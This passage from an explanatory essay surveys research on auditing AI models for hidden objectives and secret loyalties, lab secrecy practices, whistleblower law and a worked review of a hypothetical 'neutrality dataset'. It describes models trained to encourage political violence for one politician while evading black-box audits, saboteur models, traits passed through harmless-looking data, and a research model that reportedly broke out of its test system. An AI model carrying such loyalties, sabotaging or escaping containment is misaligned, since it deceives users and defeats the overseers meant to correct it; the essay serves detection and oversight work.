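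The fastest discovery took one researcher 90 minutes. The organizers then split his team in two so that the others could continue without his answer. He had used a tool that divides a model's internal activity into features and displays the training text that activates each one. Marks and colleagues later used the sentence he had typed to run an ordinary search of the data by meaning, and a revealing document ranked 20th. Access to the data therefore seems to have mattered more than access to the model's internals, although the tool also worked in some cases where the search failed.

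The fourth team, researchers from outside Anthropic, could only query the model. They identified fewer than 15 percent of its habits and never found the cause. One difficulty was that they could not rule out that someone had trained each habit directly, a theory the training data could have eliminated. Similarly, the outsiders who measured Volkswagen's exhaust could see what the cars did but not why.

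In a trial run before the contest, Fabien Roger had the same full access as the first two teams, but to an early version of the model, and failed to find the objective in nine hours. Some of the official teams also lost time on false leads. For instance, the model tended to mention the atomic numbers of elements, and auditors searched those numbers for coded messages.

An executive would be unlikely to leave documents explaining his purpose in the training data. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that such documents made their test easier than a real audit might be, because the data may not contain a written description of a real objective. Their result is good evidence that people who can search the data will find an explanation if there is one, but much weaker evidence about a dataset that contains only examples of the behavior.

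### Knowing the principal's name

Roger later worked with Alfie Lamerton on a hidden objective closer to the one an executive might want. For *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, they trained models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights to favor one politician. When a user held extreme views and acting on them would benefit the politician, the models encouraged the user to act, even violently. Otherwise the models behaved like ordinary assistants. They gave this encouragement in about 70 percent of test conversations that met the condition, but in at most 1 percent when the conversation concerned a different politician.

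Lamerton and Roger then tested how much an auditor would have to know to detect the secret loyalty. They questioned the three models as if the auditor knew only that a model might have a hidden objective, then as if she also knew that it might be secretly loyal to someone, and finally as if she also knew what kind of conversation would trigger the loyalty. At each level, they used five ways of questioning and collected 30 answers per model for each. They found no sign of the loyalty in any of the 450 answers at each level.

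The results improved when the auditor knew the politician's name, even without knowing the trigger. The best method, asking about the loyalty directly, exposed it in 5 of 30 answers from the middle-sized model. Other methods still found nothing.

In this experiment, knowing the name was more useful than knowing when the loyalty appeared. A rater who believed the cover story could therefore help an outside auditor more than she realized, because the auditor could use the names from her queue to decide which ones to test.

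Even an auditor who knew both the name and the trigger could be misled. An automated auditing system given both held 20 conversations with each model and found the loyal behavior in 40 to 50 percent of them. But the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70 percent of its conversations before anyone had trained it to be loyal. Extreme questions can draw extreme answers from a weak model, so an auditor needs a baseline. When Lamerton and Roger questioned the middle-sized model about the right politician, 18 percent of the answers looked loyal, compared with 4 to 8 percent for each of four other politicians.

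This suggests that an auditor could try many names and look for one that stands out, but this could take many conversations. At 20 conversations for each pairing of a principal with a trigger, testing 25 possible principals and ten possible triggers would require 5,000 conversations, and testing 2,000 insiders with the same triggers would require 400,000. An auditor would have to shorten the list first, perhaps by asking who could have influenced the training.

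### What a rater could tell from single items

Reading training data one item at a time works well when the items are objectionable on their own. Lamerton and Roger had an AI monitor read 100 random conversations from each of several training datasets and rate how concerning they were, from 1 to 5.

| Share of loyalty examples in the dataset | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, loyalty examples |
|---|---|---|
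| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

The first sample should have contained 12 or 13 loyalty examples, so the monitor probably gave its top rating to fewer than half of them. It also gave that rating to two innocent conversations each time. But an investigator needs only one good example to start asking questions, and these examples encouraged political violence. A human reader would have noticed them too, though a manager might have said they were for safety research.

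Some training data contain nothing that a reader would notice. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a model can acquire a trait from harmless-looking data that never mention it. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) summarize and build on this finding in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) reported that training data could pass a safety monitor similar to those Anthropic uses and still misalign a small research model. They deliberately made the test one-sided, and such monitors are only one of the company's defenses.

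A rater could therefore read every item in her queue carefully and still not know what the data would do to a model. Her chance *q* of exposing the scheme in the witness formula might be close to zero. The executive could truthfully tell an auditor that hundreds of people had read the data and found nothing wrong.

The imaginary neutrality project falls between these extremes. Its items would mention the executive, so they would mean something to a reader. But each judgment could be defensible, and only the pooled scores would show that he was getting special treatment.

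### What the whole dataset can reveal

Some patterns of this kind are easy to measure across all the ratings, though no single rating would show them. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compared three collections of preference data to see which traits the raters had rewarded. Raters in all three favored wordier answers, with scores from 0.16 to 0.34 on a scale where zero means no preference. Politeness scored about 0.15 in two of the collections but only 0.01 in the third. An auditor could use the same approach to check whether answers that flatter one executive win more often than answers that flatter his rivals.

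Hu and colleagues went further and recovered traits that no reader could see in the data. In their main experiment, each dataset consisted of 10,000 lists of numbers that encoded a preference for a cat, dog, eagle or owl. They gave examples from the data to an AI model, which proposed descriptions of the hidden trait and received a score for each attempt. The model did not name the animal in any of the 20 trials, while their own method succeeded in 18.

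The method looks for an instruction that would explain the data as a whole. Let *x* be a request in the dataset, *y* the answer to it, and *s* a possible instruction, such as one to love cats. The original model assigns the answer a probability *p*(*y* | *x*, *s*), and the method searches for the instruction that minimizes the average surprise:

average of −log *p*(*y* | *x*, *s*)

The average was 0.523 with no instruction. The instructions the method found lowered it to 0.437, close to the 0.410 produced by the true instructions. The gap is too small for someone to notice in one list of numbers but becomes clear over thousands of lists.

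To do this calculation, an auditor must know which model the data came from and have access to it. Without records of the dataset's origin, a file of numbers would therefore be much harder to interpret.

Hu and colleagues also filtered real preference data to keep only the comparisons that fit a hidden instruction, and they reliably recovered the instruction from what remained. An auditor might therefore be able to tell if an executive had let raters work honestly and then kept only the scores he wanted.

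In some cases the method identified the trait even though training on the data had not changed the model. Examining the data can therefore expose a failed attempt that nobody would notice by testing the finished model.

None of these measurements can prove intent. The raters in the three preference collections may have favored long answers because they liked them, and a pattern that favors an executive could arise by accident. To tell the difference, an investigator would need to know who ordered the data, which items were discarded and the reason given. The data engineers are most likely to have that information.

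This changes the picture of the invented company with 194 unwitting employees. The earlier calculation gave each of them a 0.5 percent chance per year of exposing the scheme. Suppose instead that 180 see only single items and have practically no chance, while the other 14 handle the assembled data and each have a 5 percent chance. The chance that at least one exposes it is then

1 − 0.95^14 ≈ 51 percent

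That is not much lower than the 62 percent for all 194 in the earlier example, but nearly all of the executive's risk now comes from 14 people. He could choose them carefully or try to keep them from seeing the full dataset. Rules about who may see the data therefore affect the chance of exposure far more than the number of raters does.

### What the trained model can reveal

Testing the finished model may reveal effects of training that nobody could have predicted from reading the data, but it is difficult to find the questions that elicit them.

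In January 2026, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a shortened version of the audit that Anthropic performs before releasing a model. They prepared five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage the company's work. An automated system produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97 percent for the three saboteurs and below 50 percent for the two harmless models.

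The automated system identified only one of the three on its own. It had usually flagged the incriminating conversations, but they were lost when it averaged scores and summarized thousands of results. The researcher found them by reading the highest-scoring conversations. Averages can reveal a slight preference spread across a whole dataset but can hide a few serious incidents, so an auditor has to check both the averages and the highest-scoring conversations.

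These saboteurs had not learned to conceal what they were doing, and one wrote in its reasoning that it had a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) introduced a harder collection of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behavior, including secret loyalties to countries. The models did not admit to these behaviors when asked. An AI investigator did best when it could use other models to write diverse test questions, but its success varied greatly with how the researchers had trained the models it was investigating.

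Auditors with access to a model's weights have other options. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes identifying hidden traits from how training changed the weights, without using the training data. In April 2026, Anthropic announced on its *Alignment Science Blog* a technique for training a model to report behaviors it had acquired in earlier training. Such methods could help an auditor if the company refused to share a dataset, but the company would still have to give her the model.

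Neither the measurements of the data nor a successful test of the model would show who wanted the model to favor someone, so an investigator would still need the company's records.

### How closely the tests resemble a real scheme

Most of the experiments used small models and simple traits that are easy to recognize, such as a fondness for owls or encouragement of political violence. A model that slightly improves an executive's reputation would be harder to catch from a single answer. But auditors would have more chances to notice a loyalty that appeared in many ordinary conversations than one that appeared only when a user held particular extreme views.

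Researchers also disagree about how widely harmless-looking data can transmit traits. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that adjusts a small set of added weights. Hu and colleagues note that the effect does not appear consistently across models, and suspect that training details explain many of the cases where it is absent. If the effect is rare in companies' full-scale training, raters have a better chance of recognizing dangerous data, because more of it would have to contain visible signs of the trait.

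The auditors had a large advantage over an employee because they knew there might be something to find. Anthropic's four teams had instructions to look for concerning behavior, time set aside for the search, and organizers who would tell them whether they were right. A rater on the neutrality project has a queue to finish, and even with access to the full dataset, she would need a reason to open it and some idea of what to count.

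The tests also give little evidence about false alarms. The saboteur audit included only two harmless models. Even if each had a 50% chance of being wrongly flagged, the auditor would have had a one in four chance of clearing both. At a real company, most models and datasets are presumably harmless, and an employee who raises a false alarm about one may not be believed the next time.

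## Secrecy inside AI companies and checks on a project's purpose, 2024–2026

An employee who wants to check a suspicion about a project usually needs permission to see it, and an AI company has legitimate reasons to refuse. Competitors and foreign governments want its research, and anyone who knows a valuable technique can leak it. Companies therefore let only the people working on a project see it, which keeps out spies but also colleagues who only want to know what a dataset is for.

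### The security case for compartments

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), published by the research organization RAND, makes a detailed case for dividing up AI research. It draws on consultations with 20 specialists, most of them in security, about how to protect the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. Between 2012 and 2023, such techniques halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. Stolen weights give a thief one model, but he can use a stolen training method in every model he builds afterward, if he has the computers and engineers to apply it.

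A company can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but a technique may exist in code, documents, slides and several people's heads. Some of the most important techniques take only a few sentences to explain, and the specialists said that such an idea could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. The threat they ranked as most serious was human intelligence gathering, which includes bribing employees, planting job candidates and drawing people out in conversation.

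A company cannot stop everyone from talking, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend limiting what each person could reveal. Compartments reduce the loss when an attacker gets into one person's account, and they mean fewer people know all of the most sensitive techniques. Groves had reasoned the same way.

The study describes five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the last. It illustrates them with an imaginary researcher, Dr. Chen, who chooses training data and needs to know how another team's secret training recipe depends on that data.

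| Security level | How Dr. Chen gets an answer | What she sees |
|---|---|---|
| None | A colleague posts the recipe in a shared Slack channel | The whole recipe |
| 1 | She opens the other team's files herself | The whole recipe |
| 2 | Her manager asks the other team's leader | A summary |
| 3 | The compartment's owner authorizes a summary, and the system logs the transfer | A summary that leaves out the techniques |
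| 4 | Two people approve the summary, and her copy carries a hidden mark | The same, but anyone who finds a leaked copy can trace it to her |
| 5 | She applies through an administrative office | The same, but she does not know who works on the recipe |

Suppose that Dr. Chen instead wants to find out whose interests the other project serves. With no compartments, or at level 1, she could read the files and decide for herself. At level 2 she would depend on two managers, either of whom could delay her request. From level 3 up, the company's systems would log her request, and requests to several compartments could set off an alert, because a spy would make the same requests. Level 4 adds surveillance of employees and "canary traps," false details that a company plants to identify whoever leaks them. An employee gathering evidence of wrongdoing could easily trigger these defenses against theft.

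Formal compartments leave an investigator more evidence than informal secrecy does. From level 3, the company keeps lists of its compartments and the people allowed into each, and a log of what passes between compartments. An auditor can ask for all of these, whereas the managers of Google's Dragonfly project avoided taking notes. Level 4 also includes compulsory vacations and job rotation, so that problems come to light while the usual person is away. Somebody would have to explain the neutrality project to a stand-in, who could then compare the explanation with the files.

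Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe levels 1 and 2 as mostly good security habits, but acknowledge that level 3 begins to slow people down and that levels 4 and 5 would change how a company operates. At level 5 nobody may work in two of the most sensitive compartments at once, which is particularly hard for AI researchers because they often have to combine ideas from different areas. The specialists disagreed about whether such measures were worthwhile, though both sides generally accepted that there was a threat and that strong security would be expensive.

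The study deals with theft and leaks and mostly leaves aside the possibility that someone in charge might misuse the secrecy. The techniques it aims to protect include new methods of selecting and cleaning data, but not raw datasets. An executive who cited security to hide the neutrality dataset would therefore be going beyond the study's argument. A competitor could profit from learning how a company builds such a dataset but would gain little from learning its purpose.

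Some projects are different because knowing their purpose would help a competitor. In 2024, for example, a competitor would have liked to know that OpenAI was training a model to reason at length before answering. A company with such a project has a real reason to hide its aim from most of the staff, but only until the product is released. That reason also doesn't justify hiding the aim from a reviewer whom the company trusts with the secret.

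### Information tenting at OpenAI

OpenAI had restricted its reasoning project in this way. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) describes a July 2025 *Financial Times* report on the company's security, which cited several unnamed people close to the company. OpenAI had been strengthening its defenses since 2024. It moved faster after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*.

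One of the measures was "information tenting," which let employees see only the projects for which they had specific clearance. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security to prevent rivals from copying* gives the example of the reasoning model o1, code-named "Strawberry." Its developers could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, so the practice had begun by then. The company also installed fingerprint scanners and kept some of its technology on computers with no internet connection.

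The early version seems to have been crude. McKay, in *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, repeats one insider's description, "You either had everything or nothing." OpenAI has since refined the approach. An all-or-nothing tent leaves many people fully informed about a project, and any of them could object to it. If the refinement means that people can now be given access to only part of a project, more employees will know something about each project and fewer will know all of it.

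OpenAI said it was not reacting to any particular breach. A spokesperson said the company was investing heavily in security and privacy to lead the industry, according to City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle*. Nothing in these reports suggests that a tent hid anything improper.

### Proposals for keeping a purpose checkable

People who study secret loyalties have suggested several ways to let colleagues check a project without giving everyone its technical secrets. As of late 2026, no company was known to have adopted all of them, though some had adopted parts.

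The easiest check is to let most employees read the complete model specification while allowing only a few to change it, with several people approving each change. Many employees could then notice a clause that favored an executive. A leaked specification might help competitors or help users get around the model's rules, but OpenAI and Anthropic publish theirs, so they evidently consider this risk acceptable. Publishing a specification does not prove that engineers train the model on the same text, so employees would need access to the version in use and to the instructions that raters and AI graders follow when applying it. Even then, they would miss a hidden loyalty that someone had put only in the training data.

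Another proposal would require several teams to approve a model before it becomes the company's main one. In a stronger version, each team contributes its own methods to the final training, so no single team controls the result. Involving more teams takes time, and each additional team has to learn something about the project, which makes it harder to keep secret.

The teams also have to be independent. If each of three teams has a 30 percent chance of noticing a hidden purpose, the chance that at least one notices is

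1 − 0.7^3 ≈ 66 percent

But if all three teams rely on the project leader's summary, a misleading one may deceive them all, and the second and third teams add very little. The teams also need managers who cannot abolish them. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeats a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denies this. Whichever account is right, a team is in a weak position if its existence depends on the executives it might have to oppose.

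Several companies already require a second person to approve certain actions. Swipe Insight's *OpenAI Unveils Security Architecture for Frontier AI Model Training* summarizes a 2024 post in which OpenAI said that more than one person had to approve access to sensitive resources and the merging of code into the version it deploys. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that two people had to authorize access to its model weights, and xAI promised the same month to stop unreviewed changes to Grok's prompt. But the second person may approve a change without asking what it is for, as the employees in the "insider threat" scenario did.

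A third kind of proposal would apply the training system's rules to executives as well. Nobody, including the chief executive, could use an unmonitored model, switch off the logs or add data without a second approval. But companies need a way to override their rules in an emergency, and executives have legitimate secrets, such as a planned acquisition, that they would not want a monitoring team to read. The person enforcing the rules may also be an engineer whom the chief executive can dismiss.

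Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for dangerous models. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, but a committee of the board oversees these decisions, so executives cannot easily overrule the group without the committee finding out. An executive with a hidden purpose would therefore prefer that the group make no recommendation at all.

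Finally, a company could clear a few reviewers to see into every compartment. They would be a spy's best targets, because each could reveal far more than an ordinary employee. They would also break the level 5 rule against working in two of the most sensitive compartments. In the Dr. Chen example, her level 5 request goes through administrators cleared for information about a project but not for its technical content. As a similar compromise, a reviewer could see who owns a dataset, why it exists, which people it mentions and how the trained model performs, without learning the training method. But descriptions are sometimes wrong, and Emilio Segrè found the danger at Oak Ridge only because he could see the containers. The reviewer would therefore need the right to inspect the data directly when an answer did not satisfy her.

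Outsiders could also do this work. In November 2026 OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The pilot includes a secure on-site workspace, discussions with employees, a way to settle disputes, and rules about publication. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said he would give outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Under information tenting, even employee-level access would not let an assessor see every project.

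### The reviews OpenAI described in November 2026

Two days after announcing the assessments, OpenAI described its pre-release model reviews in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into research, use by the company's own staff, and release to the public. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 covers the document at length in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). To move to the next stage, a model must pass a safety review that covers both the model and its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group may check the decision, overseen by the board's committee.

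OpenAI introduced the stricter rules after one of its research models broke out of an isolated test system in July and got into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The reviews therefore concentrate on models that misbehave on their own or help criminals. For example, before employees can use a model for ordinary work, OpenAI tests whether it gets around security restrictions and replays records of earlier coding sessions to see how the model tends to behave. None of the tests in the account compares how a model treats different people, so a model with a mild preference for one executive could pass them all without deception.

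Some of the new controls would still help someone investigating a hidden purpose. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors its models in most uses, including every internal use that involves tools. If that includes requests from executives, an executive who asked a model to help train a secret loyalty would leave a record. OpenAI also manages its research jobs through a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds, however researchers wrote their programs. A reviewer could use such a system to look for training runs that nobody had told her about, if she had access to it and every run went through it.

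Any employee can also propose that OpenAI publish an account of an incident in which a safeguard failed. Staff who notice a problem can therefore bypass their own managers, but if people disagree about publishing, the decision goes to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of company leaders.

The company's plans for overseeing training may matter more. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to write structured safety documents before continuing any advanced run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that uses rewards. Ideally these would become "safety cases," the organized, evidence-based arguments about risk that the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and is still working on the rules. If the documents had to state where each dataset came from and why the company was using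 it, a reviewer could check the purpose before training finished. Documents that had to cover only the run's dangers would help the reviewer much less.

### What a whistleblower has to believe

A company's own rules offer some protection, and an employee can also take her concerns to the government. OpenAI has published a separate governance framework explaining how its practices meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. It covers risks including cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and harmful manipulation. Such categories don't easily cover a chatbot that quietly protects an executive's reputation, and whistleblower laws have a similar gap.

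California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It protects employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their own superiors or certain colleagues who can investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has violated the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a "catastrophic risk." The act limits that term to certain kinds of incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage.

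The rater on the imaginary neutrality project would not qualify. She works for a contractor, she does not assess safety incidents, and nothing she sees at work threatens 50 lives. An evaluator inside the company might qualify if she had reason to think that it had lied about how it manages catastrophic risks, but a company could hide a chief executive's favorable treatment without lying about those risks. California's older whistleblower law protects employees much more broadly, though they still need reasonable cause to believe that they are disclosing a violation of law. It is not obvious which law a company would violate by secretly training a chatbot to flatter its chief executive. Consumer protection law might apply if the company had advertised the model as impartial, and it might have breached a contract if it had sold the model to the government on that basis.

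The EU's Whistleblower Directive covers more people, including contractors, subcontractors' staff and former workers. To be protected, a person needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and concerns a breach of EU law in an area the directive covers. Reasonable suspicions count as information, so the person doesn't need proof. The EU's AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of the act itself. A rater in Ireland could therefore have more protection than one in California, though both would need some idea of what the company was doing wrong.

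In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would cover contractors as well as employees. It would protect reports about violations of federal law involving AI, security failures that could let someone steal the technology, and a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The person reporting would again need a reasonable belief.

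A standard of reasonable belief protects people whose suspicions turn out to be wrong, but it does little for people who suspect nothing, such as the rater and the contractor in the opening example. The infrastructure engineer knows that two executives control a dataset she cannot open. But restricted datasets are normal in a company that uses information tenting, so this would hardly give her reasonable grounds to suspect a crime.

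Such workers are more likely to have a question than wrongdoing to report. A company could appoint someone outside the project to take their questions, protect them from retaliation for asking, and require that person to find out the answer even if she isn't allowed to share it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include reporting channels and whistleblower protection among the measures for level 2, where need-to-know first appears, so they evidently see no conflict between these measures and need-to-know.

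### A review of the "neutrality dataset"

Suppose a reviewer has to answer such a question. Her company is about to train its next chatbot on a "neutrality dataset" of 40,000 comparisons between answers about public figures. She reports to the board's safety committee and is cleared to see the project's records and data. She has a week to find out whether the dataset trains the chatbot to be neutral.

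The reviewer first asks who owns the dataset. The records should name a person who can explain why the company needs it and who has the authority to withdraw it. If they name only a team, or a manager who has left, someone probably reorganized the department and forgot to update the page. In that case, somebody should be able to take responsibility within a day or two. The reviewer would be more concerned if each person referred her to another until she reached an executive who would not normally be involved in preparing data.

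The project owner should have a written purpose specific enough for the reviewer to decide whether an item belongs. "Improve neutrality" would justify almost any item. If the purpose is instead to "make answers about politicians and business leaders equally fair to their supporters and critics", the reviewer can ask why a third of the items concern one company's management. Many honest projects have vague purposes because they began as experiments, and many people write the purpose down only when a reviewer asks. She can check the document's date and compare the stated purpose with early emails or the instructions that raters received. A purpose written long after the project began is a poor record of what people originally intended, but the delay isn't evidence that they intended something else.

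She also asks how the team will know that the dataset has worked. A suitable measure might be Stray's standard of equal approval, with separate results for each public figure. The team may have measured only whether users preferred the new answers overall, perhaps because that test already existed and the deadline was close. That would be an ordinary failing, which the team could correct by running another test. It would be more troubling if someone had separate results for the chief executive and would not show them to her.

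For her own test, the reviewer writes short, invented accounts of business disputes and asks the model to summarize them, changing only which public figure is named. Graders then judge each summary without seeing the name. She uses invented disputes rather than asking whether each of two executives misled investors, because one of them may have done so.

Suppose that she collects 400 summaries for each name, and that the graders call 62 percent of those about the company's chief executive favorable, compared with 50 percent for an executive at another company. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is

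√(0.62 × 0.38 / 400 + 0.50 × 0.50 / 400) ≈ 0.035

or 3.5 percentage points. Chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about twice that, so a gap of 12 points needs an explanation. A gap of 5 points would not stand out in a test of this size. She would need at least 800 summaries for each name, and preferably several times as many, to detect it. Comparing many names causes a different problem. If she uses a threshold that chance crosses 5 percent of the time, and tests 20 names independently, she has a 64 percent chance of finding at least one apparent favorite where there is none.

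Even a real gap may have an innocent cause. The model may have been trained on thousands of the company's press releases, or lawyers may have told raters to be careful about accusing the company's staff. To check, the reviewer should run the same test on a version of the model from before the neutrality training. If that version has the same gap, the dataset did not create it but failed to remove it. If the gap is new, the dataset may have caused it, and she can ask who chose the relevant items. A model that passes may still favor the executive in circumstances she did not test, as the audits of narrow loyalties showed.

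The reviewer then has to confirm that the company trained the model on the data she examined. When she approves the dataset, she can record its cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Changing one character produces a different code. The training system calculates the hash again when it loads the data, and she compares the two hashes. This works only if the people running the project cannot alter her record or the system's log. Matching hashes also do not show how often the system used each item, so the log has to include the settings that control this.

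Suppose the hashes differ, and the file used for training contains 38,600 comparisons instead of 40,000. An engineer explains that he removed 1,400 duplicates and damaged items after the approval. Such cleaning is common, so this would be the most likely explanation before any further checks. The reviewer can test it by comparing the files. If 5 percent of the approved items concerned the chief executive, a cleanup unrelated to him should have removed about 70 of them, and chance could not explain the removal of 900.

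The removals could still have a harmless explanation. A supplier might have sent a faulty batch that was mostly about technology executives, for example. In that case, the removed items should have visible faults and include similar items about other people. The engineer should also have been as likely to remove comparisons in which raters preferred praise of the chief executive as those in which they preferred criticism. If nearly all of the missing items would have taught the model to criticize the chief executive, a faulty batch does not explain the engineer's choice of what to remove.

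Honest projects will often fail at least one of these checks. If an honest project had a 20 percent chance of failing each of the five, and the failures were independent, only about 33 percent (0.8^5) of honest projects would pass them all. If a company treated every failure as evidence of wrongdoing, its staff would soon fill in the forms carefully and tell the reviewer as little as possible.

Failing two of the more demanding checks is stronger evidence, but it can still mislead. In a hypothetical set of 100,000 such projects, 100 have a hidden purpose. If 60 percent of the covert projects and 4 percent of the honest ones fail both the name test and the data comparison, reviewers would find 60 covert projects and 3,996 honest ones, so about 1.5 percent of the projects that failed both would be covert. The real proportions are unknown, but covert projects are presumably rare. The reviewer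 would therefore do better to hold back the dataset and ask the engineer for something she can verify, such as the email in which he complained to the supplier about the faulty batch.
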